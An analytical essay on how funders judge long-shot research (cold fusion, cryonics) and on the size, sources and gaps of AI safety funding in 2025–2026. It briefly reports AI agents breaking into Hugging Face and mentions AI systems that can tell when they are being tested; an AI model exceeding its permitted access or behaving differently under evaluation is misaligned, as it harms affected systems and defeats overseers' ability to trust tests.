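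No reviewer wanted a dedicated federal programme, but nearly all thought agencies should consider good individual proposals. Both reviews therefore gave sensible advice, but it had little effect because few academic laboratories wanted to work on a subject with such a bad reputation. Some research continued elsewhere. The Naval Research Laboratory's *LENR Briefing*, a later survey for the Pentagon, judged it premature to spend more.

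### Google's $10 million test

In 2015 Matt Trevithick of Google approached Curtis Berlinguette, a chemist at the University of British Columbia. With $10 million from Google, they assembled about 30 researchers from several North American institutions to reexamine cold fusion, according to Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019). Trevithick said in the University of Maryland's *Scientists revisit the cold case of cold fusion* (2019) that Google had found bold claims but little current, credible data.

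The team avoided publicity and had its members review each other's work. It tested three prominent claims.

| Earlier claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Palladium gives off excess heat when it holds more than 0.875 hydrogen atoms per metal atom | Load palladium samples and measure their hydrogen content | The team almost never got past 0.875 |
| Nickel powder and a hydrogen compound give off over 10% more energy than they receive | Heat 420 samples in specially built calorimeters, which measure heat | No excess heat |
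| Pulses of deuterium ions striking palladium produce tritium | Bombard palladium wires, in some cases for weeks | No extra tritium |

The nickel test was the most informative. The team designed it to have a 98 per cent chance of detecting a 9 per cent excess of heat. They usually ran each set of conditions in four identical calorimeters, with control experiments before and after every sample. Finding no excess heat was therefore good evidence against the claim, at least for the conditions they tried.

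The palladium result was much weaker because the team rarely created the conditions in which the heat was supposed to appear. The team also found errors in an older calibration that overstated how much hydrogen the palladium held, so some earlier experimenters may not have reached those conditions either.

Frank Close, an Oxford physicist, thought Google's cold fusion project was a waste. He said in Silicon Republic's *Google gives up on taboo cold fusion dream after spending $10m* that established science ruled out cold fusion and that "you cannot prove a negative". The team replied that the work had also improved methods for measuring heat and studying hydrogen in metals, which matter for energy storage and catalysis.

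In 2025 Berlinguette's laboratory reported a more striking by-product. The team fired deuterium ions at palladium, which causes ordinary fusion, and used an electrochemical cell to push more deuterium into the metal from the other side. This raised the fusion rate by 15 per cent, according to Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025), although the machine produced less than a ten-billionth of the energy it used. Ball, in *Has the case for fusion gone cold*, writes that the team "has now been vindicated". That is fair if it means hydrogen in palladium was worth studying, but the result does not support the 1989 claim, because the ion beam caused the fusion.

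### The price of a long shot

Testing an idea that is probably wrong can still be a good purchase. Suppose a funder thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that cold fusion is real, and that a $10 million test would detect a real effect half the time. If the discovery would be worth $1 trillion after all later costs, the test has an expected value of $50 million:

1/10,000 × 1/2 × $1 trillion = $50 million

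If the chance is one in 50,000, the $10 million test only breaks even, and if it is one in a million, the test is worth just $500,000. Nobody can reliably tell such small probabilities apart, so the calculation can't show that Google chose well, but it explains why someone might reasonably pay for a $10 million test and refuse a $1 billion programme.

A funder could use this reasoning to justify almost anything by imagining a large enough benefit. It would also be a mistake to keep funding the same test, because a repeat would probably miss a real effect for the same reason the first test did. Several of the 2004 reviewers thought more experiments like those of the previous 15 years would teach scientists little.

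ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency for risky research, funded a different set of tests. In February 2023 it announced $10 million for eight projects, according to Nuclear News' *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions* (2023). ARPA-E's *Low Energy Nuclear Reactions Project Descriptions* (2025) lists awards from $295,924 to $2 million. The largest went to MIT to look for neutrons and unusual isotopes, which are harder to explain without a nuclear reaction than a little extra heat is. Texas Tech University agreed to test for nuclear products for the other teams, so they would not have to rely only on their own measurements.

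The smallest award is harder to defend. It paid the company Amphionic to optimise palladium electrodes for "controlled LENR exploitation" before anyone had shown that low-energy nuclear reactions (LENR) occur. In *U.S. Department of Energy Announces $10mm in Funding to Projects Studying LENR*, ARPA-E's director, Evelyn Wang, also hoped that the teams might "conclusively show" that the area had no promise. The 1989 panel had already explained why nobody could show this. A more realistic aim is to find out whether the best available experiments give any reason to continue.

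### Cryonics

Cryonics companies preserve people at very low temperatures when medicine can no longer keep them alive, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Muehlhauser's survey for Open Philanthropy reports that companies preserved only about 250 people between the 1960s and 2017, and that the field attracted little money or scientific attention.

Scientists who study the effects of cold on living tissue were openly hostile to cryonics. According to a history by a supporter of the field, who may be biased, they called its practitioners frauds until they were threatened with a lawsuit. They also kept supporters out of their professional societies and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. This hostility may have kept good researchers away, but it is little evidence of whether cryonics could work.

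Nobody has revived a person preserved by cryonics, and no experiment today can establish what future medicine will be able to do. A funder could pay for research on how much of the brain's fine structure survives preservation. Severe damage would count heavily against cryonics, but even good preservation would not show whether revival will ever be possible. The case for a large programme is weak until someone has done this research well, but a funder who would value a successful revival has some reason to pay for the smaller study.

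### The ideas nobody remembers

If funders reject 1,000 ideas and the ten excellent ones later become famous, someone who studies only the famous cases will find that the funders were wrong every time. But those ten cases provide no evidence about the value of funding the other 990, which might all be worthless or might include many good ideas that their inventors abandoned.

The table compares these two possibilities. Each idea costs $1 million to fund, and each excellent one is worth $50 million. The ten famous ideas succeeded without the grants, so funding them would only have made them succeed sooner, which is worth $10 million per idea.

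| | The other 990 are worthless | 40 of the other 990 are excellent |
|---|---|---|
| Famous successes | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of funding all 1,000 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Gain from the famous ideas | $100 million | $100 million |
| Gain from the abandoned ideas | $0 | $2 billion |
| Net result | −$900 million | +$1.1 billion |

Survivorship bias can make funders look either worse or better than they are. To help find out which, an agency could fund a random sample of the proposals it would normally refuse. Suppose it would refuse 1,000 proposals, of which 10 were excellent and the other 990 were worthless. A sample of 100 would then contain about one excellent idea on average. If 40 of the 990 were also excellent, it would contain about five.

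A different error comes from hindsight, since people who know how a decision turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was. Critics thought Google's project looked foolish in 2019, and admirers thought it looked far-sighted in 2025, but Google had to decide with what it knew in 2015. A fair judgement would depend on the odds and the quality of the test in 2015. Even then, the counterfactual effect would remain uncertain, as it does for an early grant to Karikó.

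### Acting fifteen years early

Some of the hardest proposals to judge concern a danger that may not arrive for decades. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), by a group that studies the future of AI, looks for past efforts of this kind. It sets six criteria:

- The danger was unlike earlier ones.
- Leading scientists were not very concerned.
- The prediction was complicated.
- The remedy was useful for little else.
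- People had one attempt, with little feedback.
- They began at least 15 years before they expected the danger to arrive.

AI Impacts found four examples that fitted fairly well. All concern nuclear weapons, and three involve the physicist Leo Szilárd. In 1934 he patented the nuclear chain reaction, and in 1936 he persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret. In 1939 and 1940 he urged physicists not to publish research that might help Germany build a bomb. He and Albert Einstein also wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, warning of a German bomb and suggesting that the United States pursue one. The fourth is H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which imagined nuclear war.

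None of these is a clear case of useful work done 15 years ahead. The patent came 11 years before the first atomic bombs and the letter came six years before them, although Szilárd may have expected the weapons to take longer. Wells wrote 31 years before them, but he may not have been trying to prevent anything. AI Impacts assessed how well the examples fitted its criteria but did not settle whether they succeeded. Success would be hard to judge for the letter, which encouraged one country to build the weapon as protection against another.

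Four examples about one hazard aren't enough to estimate a success rate, especially without a list of similar efforts that failed. AI Impacts points out that successes might be rare because few people try or because most who try fail, and only the second would be a reason for pessimism. The criteria also exclude much of the early work that a sensible funder would prefer. The search for asteroids, for example, wouldn't qualify because scientists took the danger seriously and astronomers could measure their progress every year.

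### Telling a neglected area from a poor one

A funder can look first at why others avoided a field. Many competent laboratories tried to reproduce cold fusion and failed, which is much stronger evidence against an idea than a series of rejected grant applications. Failed replications also vary in strength, and the Google team's nickel tests were much stronger evidence than its palladium tests.

Funders can also look at how results change over time. A real effect usually becomes larger or more reliable as researchers learn to control it, which happened with messenger RNA but not with cold fusion. Different measurements of an effect should also agree, but the heat and radiation measured in cold fusion experiments did not. Before paying for an experiment, a funder can ask the idea's supporters which result would make them give up the idea.

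These signs can mislead. Researchers in the 1960s failed to train neural networks with several layers, so a funder who looked only at recent progress would have rejected them. A lack of progress should count for less when only a few small groups have tried. Anyone who draws these signs from well-known cases already knows how those cases turned out, so the signs will seem more reliable than they are. Funders could test them by recording their predictions and later checking what happened to the proposals they refused as well as those they funded.

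Where a cheap trial is possible, it can replace much of this guesswork. In the earlier example, only ten of the 1,000 rejected ideas were excellent. If a $50,000 trial passed 80 per cent of the excellent ideas and 5 per cent of the rest, testing all 1,000 would cost $50 million. About 58 would pass, eight of them excellent, and funding all 58 would cost another $58 million. The funder would spend $108 million to get eight excellent ideas, instead of $1 billion to get ten.

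The eight ideas would be worth $400 million if they would otherwise have been lost, but only $80 million if the grants just made them succeed sooner. In that case, even this careful funder would lose money.

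## How much money does AI safety research get, and who goes without?

Until recently, few funders supported AI safety research. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, estimated that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put yearly spending on reducing the risks from AI at $10 million to $50 million. A single grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, now commits far more than that. According to its September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

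The 2017 and 2020 figures estimate the whole field's spending in a single year, while Coefficient Giving's figures count money that one organisation promised, sometimes for several years ahead. Funding has grown very large by any definition, but comparing $9 million directly with $1 billion exaggerates the growth.

### Three totals for the same year

Coefficient Giving's AI funding for 2025 was $157 million, $351 million or $409 million, depending on what the total includes. The $157 million, from its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), covers technical research on AI safety. The $351 million also includes AI security and field-building. The $409 million comes from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the online funding platform Manifund last updated on 1 November. This figure is the sum of published grants from two Coefficient Giving funds, one of which also supports work on other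 global catastrophes.

If the $157 million is part of the $351 million, technical research received about 45 per cent of the money in 2025, up from 27 per cent in 2024. The rest went to things like fellowships, courses, events and computer security. If that share holds in 2026, technical research would get about $450 million of the expected $1 billion. The figure may be higher, because this year Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution.

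Counting commitments also exaggerates growth in a year when funding rises quickly, because multi-year grants are counted in full at the start. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be untrustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. These grants add about $138 million to the year's commitments, but if they were paid in equal instalments, the two groups would receive about $58 million a year.

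Outsiders can't yet check the total for 2026. In mid-October, Manifund found $287 million of grants for the year in Coefficient Giving's public lists, but Coefficient Giving says it committed $352 million in August alone. The lists did not include the grants to Resolution and Redwood.

### The other donors

The table gives Manifund's estimates for the main donors, in millions of dollars. The 2026 figures are a mix of plans, targets and extrapolations.

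| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Includes commitments for later years |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Has not published a list of its AI grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target from a job advert it has since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit that includes other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | 100 | Plan for the full year |
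| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Includes some work outside AI |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Has not published its results |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Mostly a lump estimate |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | Some pass on other donors' money |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | Counts some money twice |

Some of the double counting comes from Coefficient Giving's $25.6 million grant to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that in turn gives small grants to individuals. The 2025 total is also too low because it omits grants Astralis was already making. Donations have clearly grown very fast, but probably by slightly less than the tripling the table suggests.

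Much of this money will not go to AI safety research. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has a single programme that covers the safety of AI models, protection against biological threats, and AI's effects on young people. The foundation has also been slow to pay. By late September it had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million.

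The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced that it would give $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund reports that this seems not to have happened, and that the announcement is no longer on the foundation's website.

### Public money

Government programmes are much smaller than the largest private ones. The US agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which pays universities to study how to understand, control and secure AI systems. An earlier DARPA request for information described projects of up to a year, costing $750,000 to $3 million or more. The current call offers about $1.5 million per project. At that price, 20 projects would cost $30 million, less than a fifth of the grant to Resolution.

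Britain's main programme is the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 people or groups applied to the first round and 60 received grants. Some of the £27 million behind it is private money. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the other backers.

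The government promised a second round for the summer of 2026. But by August the UK AI Security Institute had announced on its programme website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. It still expected to offer other academic grants.

In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia promised British researchers computing time that it valued at $250 million over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. This could be very useful to universities that can't afford large experiments. But they can't pay salaries with computing time, and it may cost Nvidia less than $250 million to provide.

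### OpenAI's 20 per cent

AI companies publish very little about what they spend on their own safety research. The best-known promise of a fixed amount came in July 2023, when OpenAI said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It created a "Superalignment" team for this work, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, but closed it less than a year later.

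*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people who knew the team's work, all of whom said it never got close to 20 per cent. The team could ask for extra chips between quarterly budgets, but senior managers routinely refused. Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after Sutskever joined the failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but another said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. In 2026 Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1 or 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

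OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that it was keeping its promise of computing power, which it said had always covered safety work across the company. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI promised the computing power to the problem and said it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also called the new team its chief bet in basic research, which is hard to reconcile with refusing the team's requests.

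The promise was also badly defined. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years or 5 per cent a year. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023 and 400,000 two years later. It would have had to give safety research 20,000 chips under the first reading and 5,000 under the second, which are 5 per cent and 1.25 per cent of the later total. A company could therefore give safety a very small share of its current computing power and still claim to have kept such a promise.

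The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still deliver most of what it promised. Like any set-aside, the pledge needed an agreed counting method and someone outside the programme to apply it.

Companies' internal spending could greatly change estimates of how much money AI safety research gets. To use invented but not absurd numbers, if the leading companies together employed 500 safety researchers at $1 million each per year, they would spend $500 million a year before paying for computing power. That is more than a quarter of what Manifund expects all the donors on its list to give in 2026. Relabelling other work as safety research could make the companies' total look much higher.

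The companies' joint fund for outsiders has been small. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set it up in 2023 with just over $10 million. According to Manifund, the fund has announced no new grants in 2026 and seems to be winding down.

### A dollar for every $390

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware count after their first-quarter results. That is about $390 for every dollar in Manifund's total. In 2025 they spent about $410 billion, or roughly $720 for every dollar of donations. Donors have therefore increased their spending faster than these companies have, though from a much smaller base.

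The two amounts are not directly comparable. Capital spending pays for buildings, chips and power equipment that will last for years and also serve cloud customers, advertising and web search. Safety researchers use some of the same chips. The donations mostly pay for people, and their total excludes whatever the companies spend on safety themselves. The four companies do not include OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop two of the leading families of AI models.

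It would be more useful to compare how many researchers and how much computing power companies devote to safety and to making models more capable, but they don't publish enough to do this. The comparison with capital spending mainly shows that doubling outside safety research would take little money by the industry's standards, not that safety research could make good use of hundreds of times as much.

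### Small and first-time applicants

In the summer of 2026, a new scheme called grantmaking.ai offered $1 million in grants for reducing existential risks from AI. According to Manifund, which distributed the money, applicants could get $5,000 to $50,000 and did not need to belong to an organisation. The scheme received 581 applications and funded 33, fewer than 6 per cent.

Some of the unfunded projects must have been poor, and the scheme screened out 143 early. But reviewers endorsed 91, so if all 33 winners were among those, 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the scheme. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding them would have cost less than $1.8 million, or about a thousandth of what Manifund expects donors to give this year. Some may have found money elsewhere, since Lightcone Commons accepts applications from grantmaking.ai into its own, much larger rounds.

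Small grants were probably hardest to get in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years a main source of them, made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. BlueDot has since filled much of the gap. By November it had made 1,181 "rapid grants", averaging about $3,000 each, and 95 grants averaging about $59,000 to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity full time. Decisions took an average of five days for rapid grants and 12 for the larger ones.

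People without connections find larger sums harder to get. As of 1 November, the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had no open application process for AI safety work, though Manifund expects them to give about $690 million together this year. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself but takes some applications, including from people who want to start new AI safety organisations.

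### Universities and other countries

Academics depend on calls for proposals that open irregularly and may not be repeated. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that focuses on academic research, closed three calls on AI safety between May and August 2026 and had not announced any winners by November. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has paused its doctoral fellowships. AI Forge's awards last only a year, so a professor can't rely on one to support a new student through a doctorate, which takes several years. Demand is high. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked which universities were interested in AI Forge.

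Researchers outside the United States and Britain have fewer places to apply. AI Forge accepts only US universities. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, has a $5 million safety fund open only to applicants in the US and Britain. The Alignment Project accepted applications from anywhere and received them from 42 countries, but the winners came from eight. This isn't evidence of bias, because nobody has published how good the applications from each country were, and 60 grants spread across 42 countries would average fewer than two per country.

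Two newer funders may help. Astralis supports groups in Europe and Asia, including China, and has funded a centre in Singapore. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund in Berlin that supports people in any country. That averages at most about €17 million a year worldwide.

### Research without a buyer

DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's guide for researchers, describes 15 problems as "underfunded and under-explored" because solving them would bring no immediate commercial benefit. One is how to find the cause when an AI system fails after a long series of actions and investigators can't see inside it. Another is how to design tests that predict what a system will do in real use, even if it can tell when someone is testing it. A third is how to build models that recognise the limits of their competence and stop to ask for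 help.

DARPA's explanation fits some of these problems better than others. The list also includes secure "sandboxes" that keep AI agents out of systems they should not access. Companies have had a strong reason to work on those since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. A company that wants to sell agents to banks or hospitals will also need tests that customers trust.

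DARPA drew up the list after a workshop with eight AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, so it is unlikely to include topics that those groups would find unwelcome. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants to support work on speed limits for AI development, off-switches and liability laws. This work might restrict companies' own products, so they have even less reason to pay for it than for anything on DARPA's list, and it probably depends more on private donors.

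### Is money or staff the limit?

Coefficient Giving wrote in September that staff time was the main thing preventing it from doing more, and that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking teams. Each would have to handle an average of about $23 million for the teams to commit $1 billion in a year.

Grantmakers can give away much more money per hour of work by making large grants. A team can commit $160 million after investigating one organisation, but would need to make more than 5,000 grants of $30,000 to commit the same amount. Coefficient Giving has tried to speed up its decisions. Twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. But a stranger asking for $30,000 is still unlikely to get much attention. A shortage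 of grantmakers can therefore leave good applicants without money even when donors have plenty to give.

AI safety is more likely to be short of experienced researchers and people who can run organisations than of beginners. MATS, a fellowship programme that trains people for AI safety research, takes about 100 people in each round and accepts only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants. It reports that more than 80 per cent of its former fellows now work full time in the field. Senior researchers and managers take years to train, which limits how much money the field can put to use.

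AI companies make the shortage worse. Coefficient Giving reports that some of the people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company. It encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries to compete, so part of the new money will raise pay instead of adding people. If an organisation's budget doubles and its cost per researcher rises by half, it can employ only a third more researchers.

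Money still matters. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving named funding and talent as the main limits on technical research, and it still rejects many good proposals. Even a few experienced researchers can use a lot of computing power, which costs money.

### How much depends on a few donors?

Coefficient Giving's share of the donations in Manifund's table falls from 72 per cent in 2025 to 54 per cent in 2026, which is still higher than MacArthur's share of nuclear security funding before it left that field. The 54 per cent figure understates how much AI safety depends on Coefficient Giving's main funders. Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife Cari Tuna provides most of its money, also promised $29 million of this year's main round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $5 million for the first round at Lightcone Commons.

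AI safety groups have already lost a large donor. The FTX Future Fund gave them tens of millions of dollars in 2022 before the cryptocurrency company behind it went bankrupt that November. Some grantees then had to return money.

A research group can reduce its dependence on any one funder by finding several. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the nonprofit received commitments in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two others. FAR.AI planned to double its team of 15 researchers. It did not say how much each funder promised, so it may still depend heavily on one of them.

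The OpenAI Foundation, the largest new donor, holds most of its wealth as a stake in OpenAI. A fall in the company's value could therefore reduce the money for safety research just when other donors who profited from AI were also cutting back. Groups that hope for the foundation's support may also hesitate to criticise OpenAI, even if nobody asks them to keep quiet.

Some funders have tried to avoid such conflicts. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in companies that work on AI or biosecurity, but since October its default has been to give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy work might affect. Most of the money that leading AI developers give to outside researchers now goes through joint funds such as the Alignment Project, which put a committee between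 the company and the grantee. This seems a reasonable compromise for technical research, but it would be a poor way to fund investigations of the companies themselves.

### Do donors narrow the agenda?

With so few large donors, researchers may choose topics they expect those donors to like. Coefficient Giving's technical grantmaking grew in 2025, largely through a call for proposals that listed the research directions it wanted. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, has warned against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors", but the organisation is becoming more active in deciding which new organisations should exist. A researcher who thinks its priorities are mistaken has few other funders of similar size to approach.

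The same people also advise several funders. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. That programme's director left for the OpenAI Foundation in July. Such overlap is inevitable in a small field, but it makes rejections from two different funders less independent than they seem.

Some recent programmes are exceptions. The Alignment Project's winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, whose group studies how rules and incentives might keep AI systems under control. One of grantmaking.ai's three reviewers asked for critiques and for "weird maybe-cool ideas". The Survival and Flourishing Fund used 12 part-time recommenders this year, in three tracks. Those in one track recommended giving $31 million, though the fund had expected to give at most $4 million in that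 track.

That variety has limits. The chief executive of the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process admitted that the company did not forward some applications its evaluators had recommended. The company does not want to support work it thinks would inflame public debate about AI. A donor can reasonably refuse to fund work it considers harmful, but the refusal matters more when the applicant has few other possible donors.

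### Is the field still neglected?

The strongest evidence that AI safety is no longer neglected is the rapid growth in its funding. When the Alignment Project began in 2025, Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time", according to DIGIT. A year later he was leading Resolution, whose single grant is several times the Alignment Project's whole budget.

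If returns are logarithmic and funding rose from $566 million to $1,852 million with nothing else changing, the next dollar would do about 31 per cent as much good as before. A donor who chose the field in 2020 because it was so neglected should reconsider.

But other changes could outweigh the fall in returns. Incidents such as the Hugging Face attack have given researchers real failures to study, and Coefficient Giving says that more capable models have made it easier to test safety methods by experiment. Many experts also expect very powerful AI sooner than they used to, which makes research that produces results quickly more valuable. Coefficient Giving isn't a neutral judge of these changes, though, because it has committed so much money to the field.

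Well-known research groups that want to expand can probably raise money more easily now than ever before. The same isn't true of unknown researchers in countries with no local funder, or of groups whose findings might embarrass both the AI companies and the donors who own shares in them.

### The case for present harms

Another objection is that donors should give more to people AI is already harming. Patients who get the wrong treatment and job applicants who are unfairly rejected because of faulty AI systems can't wait for research on machines that may never exist. These harms are also easier to count, so funders can find out whether their grants are working.

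Groups that work on these problems also struggle to get money. The European AI & Society Fund's *What we learnt from the Ecosystem Grants Programme open call* describes an earlier scheme that offered €30,000 grants for public interest work on AI, including work with communities that AI directly affects. The scheme received 159 applications and could fund seven, a lower success rate than grantmaking.ai's. The fund wrote that it had to reject many brilliant projects.

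The two kinds of work compete for money less than this argument implies. Granted AI, a company that writes about grants, reports that ten foundations, including Ford, Mellon and Mozilla, have pooled money in a programme called Humanity AI. These foundations have long been committed to democracy, the arts or an open internet, so they would be unlikely to fund alignment research if they closed the programme. Donors who give to AI safety because they fear a global catastrophe might likewise move their money to preventing pandemics or nuclear war before funding work on unfair hiring software.

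Some research also helps with both. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announces 20 grants of up to £200,000 for protecting systems such as healthcare, transport and financial markets from AI-related risks. Better ways to trace why a model made a decision could help a rejected job applicant as well as a researcher worried about deception. Donors who do have to choose will decide based on how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much they think research could reduce the risk, and they can't estimate either from the number of rejected applications.
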